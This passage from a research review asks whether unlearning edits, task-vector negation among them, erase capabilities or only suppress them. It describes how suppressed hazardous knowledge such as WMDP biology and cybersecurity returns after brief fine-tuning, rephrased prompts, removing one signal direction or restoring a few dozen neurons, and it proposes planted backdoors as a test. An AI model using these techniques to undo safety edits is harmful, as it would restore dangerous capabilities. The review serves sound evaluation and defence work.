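The other result comes from a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the internal features of a network whose weights stay fixed. The probe recovered the forgotten classes after every approximate editing method the paper tested, including its own. This is like a relearning test that trains only a new final layer. The features still separate the forgotten classes, but the features of a model retrained without those classes might separate them too. Without the retrained model's probe score, we can't calculate how much of the recovery comes from incomplete forgetting.

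The location of the edits also suggests suppression. *Unmerge* worked better when it left the early layers unchanged. In most versions for ResNet-50, it changed only the last 8 to 18 of the 53 convolutional layers and the final classifier. The earlier layers still process a picture of a tree exactly as they did before the edit, so fine-tuning would need to repair only the later layers.

### Failures in language models

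Plain negation has worked less well in larger language models. In *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning*, Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024) tried to stop three models from answering harmful questions. They fine-tuned each model on harmful answers and subtracted the resulting task vector with λ = 1. They then used GPT-4 to judge whether the edited models' answers were harmful.

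They compared this with their own method, SKU, which also subtracts a vector obtained by fine-tuning. Besides the usual question-and-answer pairs, SKU fine-tunes the model on harmful answers paired with the wrong questions. It also trains the model to answer ordinary questions differently from the original model, so that subtracting the vector should bring those answers back toward the original's.

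| Model | Harmful answers: original | Plain negation | SKU | Perplexity on normal prompts: original | Plain negation | SKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | 54% | 29.5% | 3% | 31.5 | 37.6 | 25.5 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 57% | 35% | 3% | 19.8 | 72.2 | 24.9 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 55.5% | 37% | 3% | 19.5 | 26.4 | 24.3 |

After plain negation, about a third of the answers were still harmful. A larger λ might have reduced that share, but LLaMA2-7B's perplexity on normal prompts had already more than tripled. SKU worked much better, and its results were almost as good on harmful questions that were not in its training data. The choice of fine-tuning data evidently matters as much as the subtraction.

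Most of SKU's advantage came from the mismatched answers. Without them, the share of harmful answers rose to between 25.5% and 34.5%. One explanation is that ordinary pairs teach a model to answer particular questions, while mismatched pairs teach it to write harmful text whatever the question. If so, subtracting what the model learned from mismatched pairs would suppress a general tendency, but the model could still hold the dangerous knowledge.

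The SKU models' answers to normal questions were fluent but very different from the original models' answers, a drawback that the perplexity scores don't show. Liu and colleagues compared each model's answers with the original's using BLEURT, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. The original models scored about 0.85, while the SKU models scored between −1.2 and −1.3. Liu and colleagues did not test whether jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, could bring the harmful answers back.

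Plain negation did even worse on the MUSE benchmark. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) started with language models trained on both the forget and retain texts in one run. They trained each model further on the forget texts until it overfitted, then subtracted the weight change from this extra training with λ = 1. The scores below measure overlap with the correct text, from 0 to 100.

| Test | Original | After subtraction | Retrained |
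|---|---|---|---|
| News: continuing forgotten articles | 58.4 | 57.2 | 20.8 |
| News: questions about forgotten articles | 63.9 | 66.2 | 33.1 |
| News: questions about retained articles | 55.2 | 55.8 | 55.0 |
| Harry Potter: continuing forgotten passages | 99.8 | 99.7 | 14.3 |
| Harry Potter: questions about the books | 59.4 | 52.4 | 28.9 |
| Harry Potter: questions about retained material | 66.9 | 64.7 | 74.5 |

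Subtraction had almost no effect on memorised text. This contradicts Lee and colleagues' claim in their introduction that task vectors are especially effective at removing memorisation.

The most likely problem is that λ = 1 was too small. Performance on the retained texts barely changed, so there was room to subtract more. The Harry Potter model had also memorised the books almost perfectly before the extra training, so the task vector was probably short.

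Who's Harry Potter, another method in the same benchmark, supports this explanation. It uses the same overfitted model but subtracts that model's predictions instead of its weights, with an adjustable scale. This lowered the score for continuing passages the model was meant to forget from 99.8 to 18.0. The extra training had therefore produced a usable signal, but subtracting the weights at λ = 1 didn't apply enough of it. The trial shows that negation can fail without tuning, but it doesn't show how well negation would work with a larger λ.

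### Subtracting one behaviour and adding its opposite

In *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (2025), Fierro and Roger get their direction from two small fine-tunes. One teaches a model a behaviour and the other teaches the opposite. If τ₊ and τ₋ are the two task vectors, the direction is τ₊ − τ₋, and weakening the behaviour gives

θ_new = θ_0 − λ(τ₊ − τ₋) = θ_0 − λτ₊ + λτ₋

Subtracting one fine-tune's weight changes from the other's cancels the changes they share, such as those from learning the format of the training examples. If both fine-tunes raise a weight by 0.05, the difference for that weight is zero; if one raises it by 0.06 and the other by 0.02, the difference is 0.04. Plain negation also subtracts the shared changes, which may cause some of its side effects.

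In *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, Fierro and Roger used such directions to reduce sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear) and to make a model misaligned. Their edits often generalised further than activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals while it runs but not its weights. Fierro and Roger checked for side effects only with narrow multiple-choice tests.

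The method is promising for changing behaviour but poorly suited to testing erasure, because the formula both subtracts a fine-tune towards the original behaviour (τ₊) and adds one towards the opposite behaviour (τ₋). If the model becomes less sycophantic, it may have learned to disagree with users while keeping everything that made it flatter them. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare the full edit with versions that use only −λτ₊ or only +λτ₋.

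### Capabilities from pretraining and from later training

Whether a model learned a capability during pretraining or later training doesn't by itself predict how far subtraction will lower the score. Subtraction greatly weakened most of the image tasks that CLIP could do after pretraining, but only partly reduced harmful answers in language models. Among capabilities from later training, it almost eliminated recognition of the CIFAR-100 classes but barely affected what models had learned from the texts in MUSE. These trials used different models, tasks and rules for choosing λ, so they don't isolate the effect of when a capability was learned.

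In a closer comparison, Tang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on TinyImageNet, a set of small pictures from ImageNet, once from ImageNet weights and once from scratch. They then used plain negation to remove ten classes of dogs and cats. The pretrained network's accuracy fell to 0.3% on the forgotten classes and 89.7% on the others, while the accuracy of the network trained from scratch fell to 8.5% and 93.3%. The pretrained network forgot more but also lost more accuracy on the other classes, which could simply reflect different values of λ.

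Pretraining more clearly affects what matching the retrained reference shows. Tang and colleagues' reference for the pretrained network also starts from ImageNet weights, then trains on TinyImageNet without dogs and cats. It scores 0% on those classes because its final layer never learned to predict them. But ImageNet contains many dogs and cats, so the pretrained features for recognizing them probably remain, and an edited model that matched this reference could still relearn the classes quickly.

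The network trained from scratch avoids this problem because its reference was never trained on dogs or cats. Results from networks without pretraining are therefore easier to interpret, though few models used in practice are trained this way.

Invented facts offer a similar advantage in language models, because pretraining can't have taught them. Tang and colleagues ran a preliminary test on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictitious authors, with the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-3B. Their edited model had a forget quality of 0.13. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the edited model with a reference model that never learned about the forgotten authors, so the test found no significant difference. The edited model scored 0.630 on general performance, and the reference model scored 0.650. Like the image results, these scores describe outputs before any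 relearning.

### The missing relearning test

None of the main results above on CLIP, GPT-2, ResNet or the larger language models includes fine-tuning the subtracted model to restore the capability. This is the biggest gap in the direct evidence, because the forget scores and the linear probe don't measure how quickly the model relearns the capability.

Researchers could extend the ResNet-50 experiments in *Unmerge* with little extra work, because the experiments already include edited models and reference networks retrained from scratch. They could run the relearning test that Siddiqui and colleagues used on other edits, and repeat it for several values of λ. Comparing how the edited and retrained networks relearn would give the clearest evidence of whether subtraction removes a capability or only suppresses it.

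A planted backdoor, which is a hidden response to a trigger such as a rare phrase, would make a good test for language models because the tester decides exactly when the model learns it. The tester could fine-tune a model on the backdoor and some useful skills together, then subtract a backdoor vector obtained from a separate fine-tune. The tester could then compare the result with the same model trained on the useful skills alone.

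The subtracted task vector should come from a separate fine-tune, because subtracting the whole original vector would just restore the starting checkpoint. The tester would then compare how quickly the edited model and the reference model learn the backdoor from a few examples of the trigger.

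## Fine-tuning tests on models edited by other methods

After brief fine-tuning, edited language models usually regain much of what they lost in the edit. This is only indirect evidence about negation, because researchers edited these models by gradient ascent, preference losses or scrambling of internal representations, not by subtracting a task vector. The models recover facts from pretraining most reliably, and they recover facts learned in a later fine-tune only in some tests.

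### How these edits compare with negation

Gradient ascent is the method most similar to negation, since subtracting a one-epoch task vector is the same as taking one gradient ascent step. Researchers often combine gradient ascent with ordinary training on a retain set, a method called gradient difference. Preference losses such as NPO also push the model away from its old answers. This push weakens as those answers become unlikely, and negation is similarly mild over long runs.

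RMU instead trains the model so that texts on the topic to be forgotten produce activations resembling random noise at one chosen layer. The later layers keep their weights but no longer receive useful input from those texts. Another approach trains the model on wrong answers, which resembles the part of Fierro and Roger's formula that adds the weight change from fine-tuning towards the opposite behaviour.

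All these methods recompute their updates at every step, and most also train on a retain set, while plain negation does neither. The algebra suggests that plain negation may be easier to reverse than these edits, but the tests below can't confirm that.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test in which fine-tuning can't supply the answers. They start from a definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If an edit has removed this fact from a model, the edited weights would have come out the same, apart from random variation in training, had the true year been 1949. With Y for the answer, θ for the trained weights and U(θ) for the edited ones, the condition is

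I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other.

Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by trying to bring facts back:

1. Collect multiple-choice questions about independent facts, so that knowing some of them doesn't help anyone guess the rest.
2. Edit the model to forget all of the facts.
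3. Fine-tune the edited model on four-fifths of them, a set of 628 called T.
4. Test it on the remaining 157, called V.

If the edit removed the facts in V, training on T can't restore them. If the edit only gave the model a general tendency to answer such questions wrongly, training on T can reverse that tendency for V as well.

Deeb and Roger applied gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers to Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. They set the strength of each edit so that accuracy on other questions fell by no more than 5%. They then measured

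recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the edited model after training on T) / (accuracy on V of the original model after training on T)

The original model gets the same fine-tuning because practice with the question format can raise any model's score.

Deeb and Roger used three sets of facts from pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, exam questions from MMLU, a general test, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on all three. Even when they applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on other questions dropped to 25%, the model still regained most of the event dates.

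The recovery rate somewhat overstates how much comes back, because a model that only guesses also scores above zero. Suppose the original model scores 70% on V and the edited model scores 61.6%, for a recovery rate of 88%. Guessing among four answers would score 25%, a recovery rate of 36%. Measured from the guessing level, the edited model has regained (61.6 − 25)/(70 − 25), or 81%, which still means the edit suppressed far more of the capability than it erased.

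Deeb and Roger also checked that the test can detect facts that are certainly still in the weights. They taught a model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98%. Then they froze those layers and edited only the second half, which lowered accuracy on the forget set to 35%. Retraining raised accuracy to 83%.

A failure to recover is weaker evidence. If an edit disabled each fact in a different part of the network, training on T might not help with V even though all the facts were still in the network. The design also requires independent facts, so it doesn't suit a skill such as programming or reading digits, where every example teaches something about the others. Many of the negation trials on CLIP targeted such skills.

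### Facts from pretraining and from fine-tuning

Deeb and Roger got different results for facts they had added themselves by fine-tuning the model on randomly generated names and birth years. They then tried to remove these facts by editing the model. The recovery rate was again high for RMU, but it was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers.

Since the original model can't score more than 100%, a recovery rate below 35% means that the edited model scored below 35%. A model that had never learned the birthdays scored 31.2% after training on T. Measured from that baseline, less than 6% of the lost accuracy returned with either method. By this test, both methods came close to erasing the birthdays. One of them, gradient difference, is closely related to negation.

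Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. They tried only one set of invented facts taught by fine-tuning, so they recommend testing edits on knowledge from pretraining too. A relearning test on a subtracted model could mislead if it used only invented facts, because negation usually targets knowledge from pretraining, and an edit that removes invented facts may fail to remove that knowledge.

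### What each kind of training data can prove

A relearning test may train the model on the forgotten items themselves, related items or unrelated text, and recovery means something different in each case.

| Fine-tuning data | What recovery can prove | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The forgotten items | Information remained, but only if a model that never learned them relearns much more slowly | The data contains the answers |
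| Related items, such as other forgotten facts or public articles on the same subject | Information remained, if a model that never learned the answers gains little from the same data | The data contains clues, or practice with the question format |
| Unrelated text, such as encyclopedia articles or mathematics problems | Information remained, because the text can't supply the answers | Repair of general damage, or a shift in which answer the model prefers |

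The table covers cases where the capability recovers. When it does not recover, the order of the evidence from strongest to weakest reverses. Failure to recover after training on unrelated text is the weakest evidence of erasure, because that training may not affect the relevant weights.

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) compared the effects of several kinds of retraining data on a single edited model. They fine-tuned the language model Llama-2-7B on lists of first names in which "Mark" often followed "Anthony", then used unlearning to stop it producing the pair. After retraining it on various texts, they counted how often the pair returned.

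| Retraining text | How often the pair returned |
|---|---|
| English names, ending in "Anthony" | 100% |
| English female names | 20% |
| Japanese text, ending in "Anthony" | 9% |
| Gibberish | 9% |
| No retraining | 0% |

Even fine-tuning on gibberish, which contains no information about names, undid a little of the edit, but a test using only gibberish would have missed most of what the model retained. Siddiqui and colleagues found much the same with images. Fine-tuning on the retain set restored more than fine-tuning on unfamiliar pictures did.

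### Relearning from related material

Hu and colleagues also studied why retraining on related material works so well. In the experiment with names, the retraining text stopped at "Anthony", so the model never saw "Mark". As its loss on "Anthony" fell, so did its loss on "Mark". The effect depended on how strongly the model had linked the names. After 17 steps of retraining, the pair returned in 100% of tests if it had appeared seven times in the original data, 23% if three times, and 0% if once.

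The edit had made both names unlikely without breaking the connection between them. Restoring one therefore restored the other.

The same thing happened with TOFU, a benchmark of invented facts about fictitious authors. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small language model, on the whole benchmark and used gradient ascent to make it forget ten of the authors. They then retrained it on questions that mentioned only one book by each author, and tested whether it could name their other books. After 30 steps of retraining, it succeeded in 40% of cases. A copy of Phi-1.5 trained only on the retraining questions scored 0%, so those questions did not reveal the other titles.

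This is fairly strong evidence of suppression, although the test covers only ten authors. It also seems to conflict with the birthdays result, in which gradient difference nearly erased facts the model had learned in fine-tuning. The most likely explanation is that Deeb and Roger made their facts independent, so retraining on one person's birthday doesn't help recover another's. In TOFU, each retraining question shares an author with a test question. Retraining on other facts about the same people might therefore recover the missing birthdays. The edits also differed in strength, and Hu and colleagues found that recovery was harder after longer gradient ascent.

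With longer retraining, the success rate fell from 40% at 30 steps to 30% at 48 and 20% at 60, because the model began to copy its training questions. When asked for another book by the author of "Promise by the Seine", it gave the correct title after 30 steps but "Promise by the River Algiers" after 48. Measuring only at 60 steps would have shown half as much recovery as measuring at 30.

Retraining on public articles can be enough to reverse an edit to knowledge learned in pretraining. Hu and colleagues edited Zephyr-7B to forget the WMDP material, then retrained it on general texts about related subjects, after filtering out passages that answered the test questions. A language model graded Zephyr's answers from 1 to 10. In one version of the experiment, which changed only a small set of added weights, the original model scored 5.9. Gradient ascent lowered the score to 1.7, and retraining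 raised it to 5.2. With NPO, the score fell to 1.0 and rose to 5.1 after retraining.

### Recovery within a few training steps

Several papers, including *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), examine how easily fine-tuning reverses these edits. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared eight editing methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They edited the model to forget the biology part of WMDP, then tried to restore its score by changing its prompts, internal signals or weights. Their fine-tuning runs used at most 16 steps and 128 examples.

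The original model answered 70% of the biology questions correctly, and the edits lowered this to between 24% and 32%. The best prompts raised accuracy only to between 27% and 39%. Changing the weights or internal signals raised it to between 57% and 71% for seven of the eight methods. Fine-tuning was especially effective, and for six methods a single training step on a batch of 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points.

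Gradient difference left the model barely able to write fluent text, with a conversation score of 0.13 compared with 0.78 for the original, yet accuracy on the forgotten questions still rose from 25% to 67% after fine-tuning. Severe damage to a model therefore does not show that an edit has removed its target. The eighth method, TAR, limited accuracy to 36% but damaged fluency just as much.

The most effective fine-tuning used biology papers, some from the forget set, so new learning might explain part of the recovery, but it is unlikely to explain most of it. WMDP has almost 1,300 biology questions, so a rise of 25 percentage points means more than 300 additional correct answers. One fine-tuning step on 64 passages could hardly teach a model that many separate facts. Practice with the question format is also an unlikely explanation, since the passages were not multiple-choice questions.

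Che and colleagues also fine-tuned the edited models on ordinary encyclopedia text. Models that regained more of the capability from this unrelated text also tended to be more vulnerable to some prompting attacks.

### Whether the recovered answers are genuine

A small independent study from 2026 used training data even further from biology. A researcher fine-tuned each of six edited versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows accuracy on the biology questions, where the original model scored 73.2%, and the change in accuracy on MMLU.

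| Editing method | Before maths training | After maths training | Change on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% | 69.5% | −3.3 |
| RMU variant | 34.0% | 57.8% | −5.9 |
| NPO | 26.8% | 49.3% | −1.8 |
| NPO variant | 27.2% | 44.3% | +2.4 |
| Training to answer "I don't know" | 35.2% | 40.4% | −6.2 |
| Gradient difference | 26.4% | 54.1% | +29.8 |

All six biology scores rose after the maths training. For gradient difference, the general score rose even more, from about the level of guessing, so the training had probably repaired a broken model, and the gain is weak evidence about biology in particular. The other five gains can't be explained this way, and the RMU model regained 92% of the accuracy it had lost.

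Even those five scores are imperfect evidence that a model has the knowledge being tested, because it can choose the right letter without it. Both NPO models produced incoherent text, so their gains may reflect only a change in which letter ranked highest.

The researcher examined this more closely after a different intervention, which removed one direction from the models' internal signals. Where the two RMU models' answers had changed, the written reasoning supported the correct answer in only 40% of cases for one model and 47% for the other. In the rest, it contradicted the chosen answer or did not support it. A smaller check after the maths training found a similar pattern.

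The edit itself caused part of the problem. Even on questions that these models had answered correctly all along, the reasoning supported the answer in only 60% to 63% of cases. Multiple-choice scores therefore overstate how much usable knowledge returns, but some does return. Neither training on school mathematics nor removing one direction adds any biology to a model, so the well-reasoned answers must draw on something the edit left behind.

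### Ruling out new learning

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that relearning tests may teach a model the answers they are meant to detect. They used Phi-1.5, which came out before TOFU, so its training data can't have included TOFU's fictitious authors. After they fine-tuned it on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about some of these authors, its accuracy on questions about others rose significantly.

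The model had no earlier knowledge to recover, and the authors have no connection with each other, so it probably learned patterns in how the questions were written, such as which wrong options tend to look implausible. An edited model could improve in the same way, and a tester would mistake the improvement for recovered knowledge.

The control for this is a model that never learned the facts and receives the same fine-tuning. The table compares scores after fine-tuning in three tests that include such a model.

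| Test | Edited model | Model that never learned the items |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, titles of invented books, 30 steps | 40% | 0% |
| Siddiqui and colleagues, unusual airplane photographs | Nearly 100% with several methods | About 50% |
| Deeb and Roger, invented birthdays, two of three methods | Below 35% | 31.2% |

New learning can't explain the results for books or photographs, but it could explain nearly all of the small amount that seemed to return for birthdays.

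For most knowledge from pretraining, no such model exists. The best substitute is to fine-tune on so little data that new learning is implausible. Feng and colleagues cite a test on a version of Zephyr-7B edited with RMU. The edit had lowered its accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%, and training on five examples from the retain set raised it to 62.4%. The model answered about 400 more questions correctly after this training, and five examples can't contain that many answers.

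Feng and colleagues also object to how testers score the answers. A tester can check which letter the model gives the highest probability, or which full answer text. After fine-tuning, the edited models recovered well on the letters but less on the full text, particularly those edited with NPO. This fits the weak reasoning in the 2026 study and suggests that testers should report several answer formats. Hu and colleagues likewise found that RMU was easy to reverse on multiple-choice questions but not on sentence completion.

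In Feng and colleagues' tests, models relearned from fewer examples when the retraining data had the same format as the data used for the edit. A test with mismatched formats could therefore make an edit look more durable than it is. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) concludes that the field still has no standard evaluation that reliably distinguishes suppression from forgetting.

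These objections weaken some individual results but not the overall argument that the edits suppress knowledge from pretraining. Because of them, a relearning test of negation needs more than one answer format as well as a reference model.

### Recovery through prompts alone

Changing the prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so if a different prompt brings an answer back, further training can't have supplied it. *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (Microsoft Research, 30 November 2026) presents such a test, and *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

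Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on TOFU, a dataset about fictitious authors, and edited it in four ways to make it forget two of those authors. A second language model then reworded 40 questions about the two in eight styles, such as role play or an appeal to academic research, and revised the prompts that failed. A third model scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

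| Editing method | Forget quality | Responses that leaked |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO, a simpler version of NPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO, which also rewards plausible alternatives | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| No edit | | 87.5% |

The edits scored well on forget quality but lowered the leak rate by only 3 to 15 percentage points. Forget quality is a p-value, so with 40 questions a high score may mean only that the sample was too small to detect a difference.

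Some responses are hard to explain except as stored knowledge. One model edited with NPO reproduced, word for word, a long sentence about how an invented author's parents had influenced his writing. The prompt contained only the question and some framing, which is too little to guess that sentence from.

Other leaks are less convincing. The paper's main example is a model that correctly gave Kuwait City as the birthplace of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which anyone might guess from his name. The judge was also unreliable. Its verdicts matched a person's on only seven of the ten responses that the person checked. In two of the other three, it counted a wrong answer as a leak. One of these gave the jobs of an author's parents as architect and journalist, when the correct answer was florist and game developer. The response repeated much of the correct answer's wording, which may have caused the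 error.

Plain questions translated into seven other languages produced far fewer leaks, 33 in 1,116 responses. Gupta and colleagues measured these leaks by overlap in wording rather than with the judge, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

Prompts can also carry information into a model, especially when a computer optimises them. Feng and colleagues estimate that a prefix of 100 tokens can hold about 1,500 bits, roughly enough to encode the correct answers to 55% of the WMDP biology questions. They trained one copy of a small model on the test answers and used it to optimise a prefix. With that prefix, the model that had not been trained on the answers improved from 39.9% to 53.8%. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that optimised inputs, which need not correspond to real words, could draw any information from a model, regardless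 of the unlearning method.

The prompts in the Microsoft study are ordinary sentences, so they have much less room for hidden answers. A leak rate for a model that never learned about the authors would show how much of the measured leakage comes from guessing and from the judge's errors. Gupta and colleagues don't report one, but they already use such a model to calculate forget quality and could run the same prompts on it. Researchers could also add a negated model to the comparison with no training beyond the fine-tune that produces τ.

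## What changes inside an edited model

Researchers who look inside edited language models mostly find that the knowledge is still there and that the edit changed how the model retrieves or outputs it. These models were edited with methods other than negation, so the findings are only indirect evidence of what negation does.

### How researchers look for surviving circuits

A low score shows that the computation fails somewhere between the question and the answer. To find where, researchers can copy some weights or internal signals from the original model into the edited one and check whether the right answer returns. Copying signals is called activation patching. If copying a small part restores many answers, the rest of what the model uses to produce them must have survived the edit.

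Researchers can also read an answer before it reaches the output. A transformer's final matrix converts the residual stream into logits, and applying that matrix after a middle layer shows which words rank highest at that point. If the right answer ranks first there but not at the end, the later layers are blocking it.

A slower approach is to compare the two models unit by unit, recording which inputs activate each unit and what it adds to the residual stream.

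Restoring signals has the same weakness as using masks on merged weights, because the restored part can bring information with it. A unit's signal late in the original network depends on everything the network has computed up to that point, which may include the answer.

### Stored facts and the signals that retrieve them

Much of a transformer's factual knowledge appears to sit in its MLP layers, which process each token separately. Each hidden unit i in such a layer has a value vector v_i, made up of its output weights, and a coefficient m_i, which measures how strongly the unit responds to the current input. The layer's output is

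m_1v_1 + m_2v_2 + … + m_nv_n

An edit can therefore hide a fact by changing either the value vectors that hold it or the coefficients that scale them. In *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) investigated which of these happens. They edited two language models, LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B, to forget ten well-known concepts each, using gradient difference and a preference loss called DPO. The concepts came from ConceptVectors, a benchmark from another 2024 paper led by Hong, *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*. That paper had already concluded that fine-tuning edits do not completely erase knowledge from the weights.

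Hong and colleagues restored the value vectors, the coefficients or the outputs of the attention heads, five layers at a time. They then compared the model's logits with the original's over the next 30 tokens of its answers:

recovery score = 1 − (squared error after restoring) / (squared error of the edited model)

Restoring the value vectors gave scores below 0.001 in every layer. Restoring the attention outputs in later layers gave scores above 0.3, and restoring the coefficients of only the last two or three layers gave scores of 0.8 or more. Restoring both the attention outputs and the coefficients gave a peak score above 0.9.

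Suppose a hypothetical unit has one coefficient and one value, and its contribution is their product. In the original model, the coefficient is 5 and the value is 2, so the unit contributes 10. The edit changes them to 0.1 and 1.9, which reduces the contribution to 0.19. Restoring only the value gives 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, which is almost no improvement, while restoring only the coefficient gives 5 × 1.9 = 9.5. The first result proves little by itself, since such a small coefficient would hide any damage to the value. The second shows that the edited value is nearly intact, because the unit still uses it and recovers most of its original contribution.

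So the value vectors of the last layers still worked after the edits. The experiment is less informative about earlier layers, because the restored coefficients came from the original model when it had almost finished computing its answer. They might have supplied knowledge that the edited model could no longer compute. The score also slightly exaggerates the recovery because it uses squared errors. At a score of 0.8, the typical error in a logit is still 45% of what it was before the coefficients were restored.

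If an edit works by changing late coefficients that many topics share, it should also disturb unrelated answers. Hong and colleagues found this with four fine-tuning methods. The more an edit changed answers about the target concept, the more it changed answers about other things. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) report a similar trade-off in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*. They measured how much each word of a prompt influenced the output and found that edits tended either to leave knowledge that emphasising keywords could bring back, or to severely damage the model's general performance.

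### Topic triggers and blocked outputs

The most detailed comparison of individual neurons (hidden units in MLP layers) is Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), which compared fine-tuned models with their originals. The fine-tuned models included public ones that other researchers had edited to forget the cybersecurity part of the WMDP benchmark. Shone and Dunlap concluded that most of the editing methods they tested appear to hide the hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

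The figures below come from *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), an account of the work by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Some edited models scored close to chance on a test of 1,987 multiple-choice questions when they had to choose a letter. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the answers. In 14 of 23 edited models, the right answer still ranked first on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before the edit.

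That result alone doesn't show whether the edit removed the knowledge or only suppressed it. A model without the knowledge might also rank many answers correctly if the wrong options read less naturally, and the account gives no score for such a model. The evidence from inside the networks is stronger and points to two different mechanisms.

Some edits act like a backdoor with the topic as its trigger. When the model reads text about cybersecurity, the edit disrupts its internal computation, and on other text it does little. The edits that looked most successful on the letter test appear to work this way. With two of the methods, K-FADE and CUT, cybersecurity questions shifted the model's internal signals in a common direction. If d is that direction, scaled to length 1, researchers can remove it from a signal x with

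x′ = x − (x·d)d

With this one direction removed, the models ranked the right answer first on between 72% and 84% of questions, up from between 32% and 47%. This is hard to explain unless the knowledge had survived, because the direction is the same for every question and can't contain the answers to hundreds of them. The scores before this repair were low enough that even the full-text test would probably have made the edits look effective.

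RMU, which trains a model to turn its signals on the forbidden topic into noise, is an earlier example of the same mechanism. The post *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* estimates the noise direction by taking the difference between the original and edited models' average signals at the last token of hazardous prompts. Stopping the edited model from writing in that direction mostly restored its ability to produce coherent text on those prompts.

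A topic trigger should also leave traces in the weights, and *Watch the Weights* (2025) reports a monitor that finds them without any training data. The monitor flagged about 91% of queries on content that models had been edited to forget, with few false alarms. An edited model evidently still recognises the topic, although recognising a topic requires much less information than storing the facts about it.

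The other mechanism blocks the answer near the output. According to 新智元, gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR all work this way. The right answer seems to form in the middle layers before the last layers suppress it. These edits increased the activation of neurons that fire on all kinds of text, by 3 to 50 times with most of the methods and by several hundred times with TAR. Because such neurons add much the same vector whatever the question is, increasing their activation can mask an answer but can't selectively delete the facts behind it.

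In several of the edited models, the researchers restored a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their state before the edit, and some of the suppressed answers ranked first again. It is unlikely that the restored neurons themselves contained those facts, because each fact is spread across many neurons. For 15 of 18 facts in the companion study, the researchers had to change between 44 and 273 neurons to make the model lose that one fact.

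### What these mechanisms suggest about negation

The account names six editing methods, and negation is not one of them, but there is reason to expect something similar from it. Negation changes a layer's output by −λτx, where x is the layer's input and τ is that layer's part of the task vector. As we saw with *Unmerge*, training changes a layer mostly along directions that its training inputs occupy, so negation changes the output most for inputs that resemble the forget set, much as with a topic trigger.

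This suggests an easy test, since anyone who has made a negated model also has θ_0. They can run both models on the forget set, average the difference between their signals, and remove that direction from the negated model. If the score recovered, the edit had only suppressed the capability. A score that stayed low would be much weaker evidence of removal, because the test could miss a disturbance that points in a different direction for each input.

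Shone and Dunlap also found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons learned in pretraining. If that holds for the fine-tune behind a task vector, τ mostly changes when and how strongly existing neurons fire. Subtracting it would make those neurons fire less on the task, or at the wrong times, but would leave what they write to the residual stream much the same.

### Edits aimed at located features

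If ordinary edits leave the stored knowledge alone, an obvious response is to find it first and change it directly. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, do this with a method called PISCES. It relies on a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits a model's signals into many features, of which only a few are active at once. PISCES works as follows:

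1. Convert each feature into the words it makes more or less likely, and select those whose words clearly belong to the target concept, with a final check by a person.
2. Use the autoencoder to split the value vectors of the MLP layers into features, and find the vectors in which the selected features are strong.
3. In those vectors, replace the strength of each selected feature with a negative number, −μ times the largest strength it has in any value vector.
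4. Rebuild the vectors and write them back into the model.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared PISCES with four other methods on eleven concepts, including Harry Potter, baseball and uranium. MEMIT and AlphaEdit change individual facts directly, while RMU and ELM use fine-tuning. To test relearning, they fine-tuned each edited model on text about the concept, excluding passages that contained answers to the test questions. The table gives accuracy on those questions as a percentage of the original model's.

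| Method | Gemma 2 2B: after edit | After relearning | Llama 3.1 8B: after edit | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 16.1% | 52.1% | 24.5% | 100.8% |
| AlphaEdit | 24.5% | 79.5% | 73.6% | 102.3% |
| ELM | 15.0% | 85.4% | 21.2% | 103.1% |
| RMU | 21.8% | 79.4% | 8.3% | 93.2% |
| PISCES | 14.3% | 51.5% | 7.7% | 65.4% |

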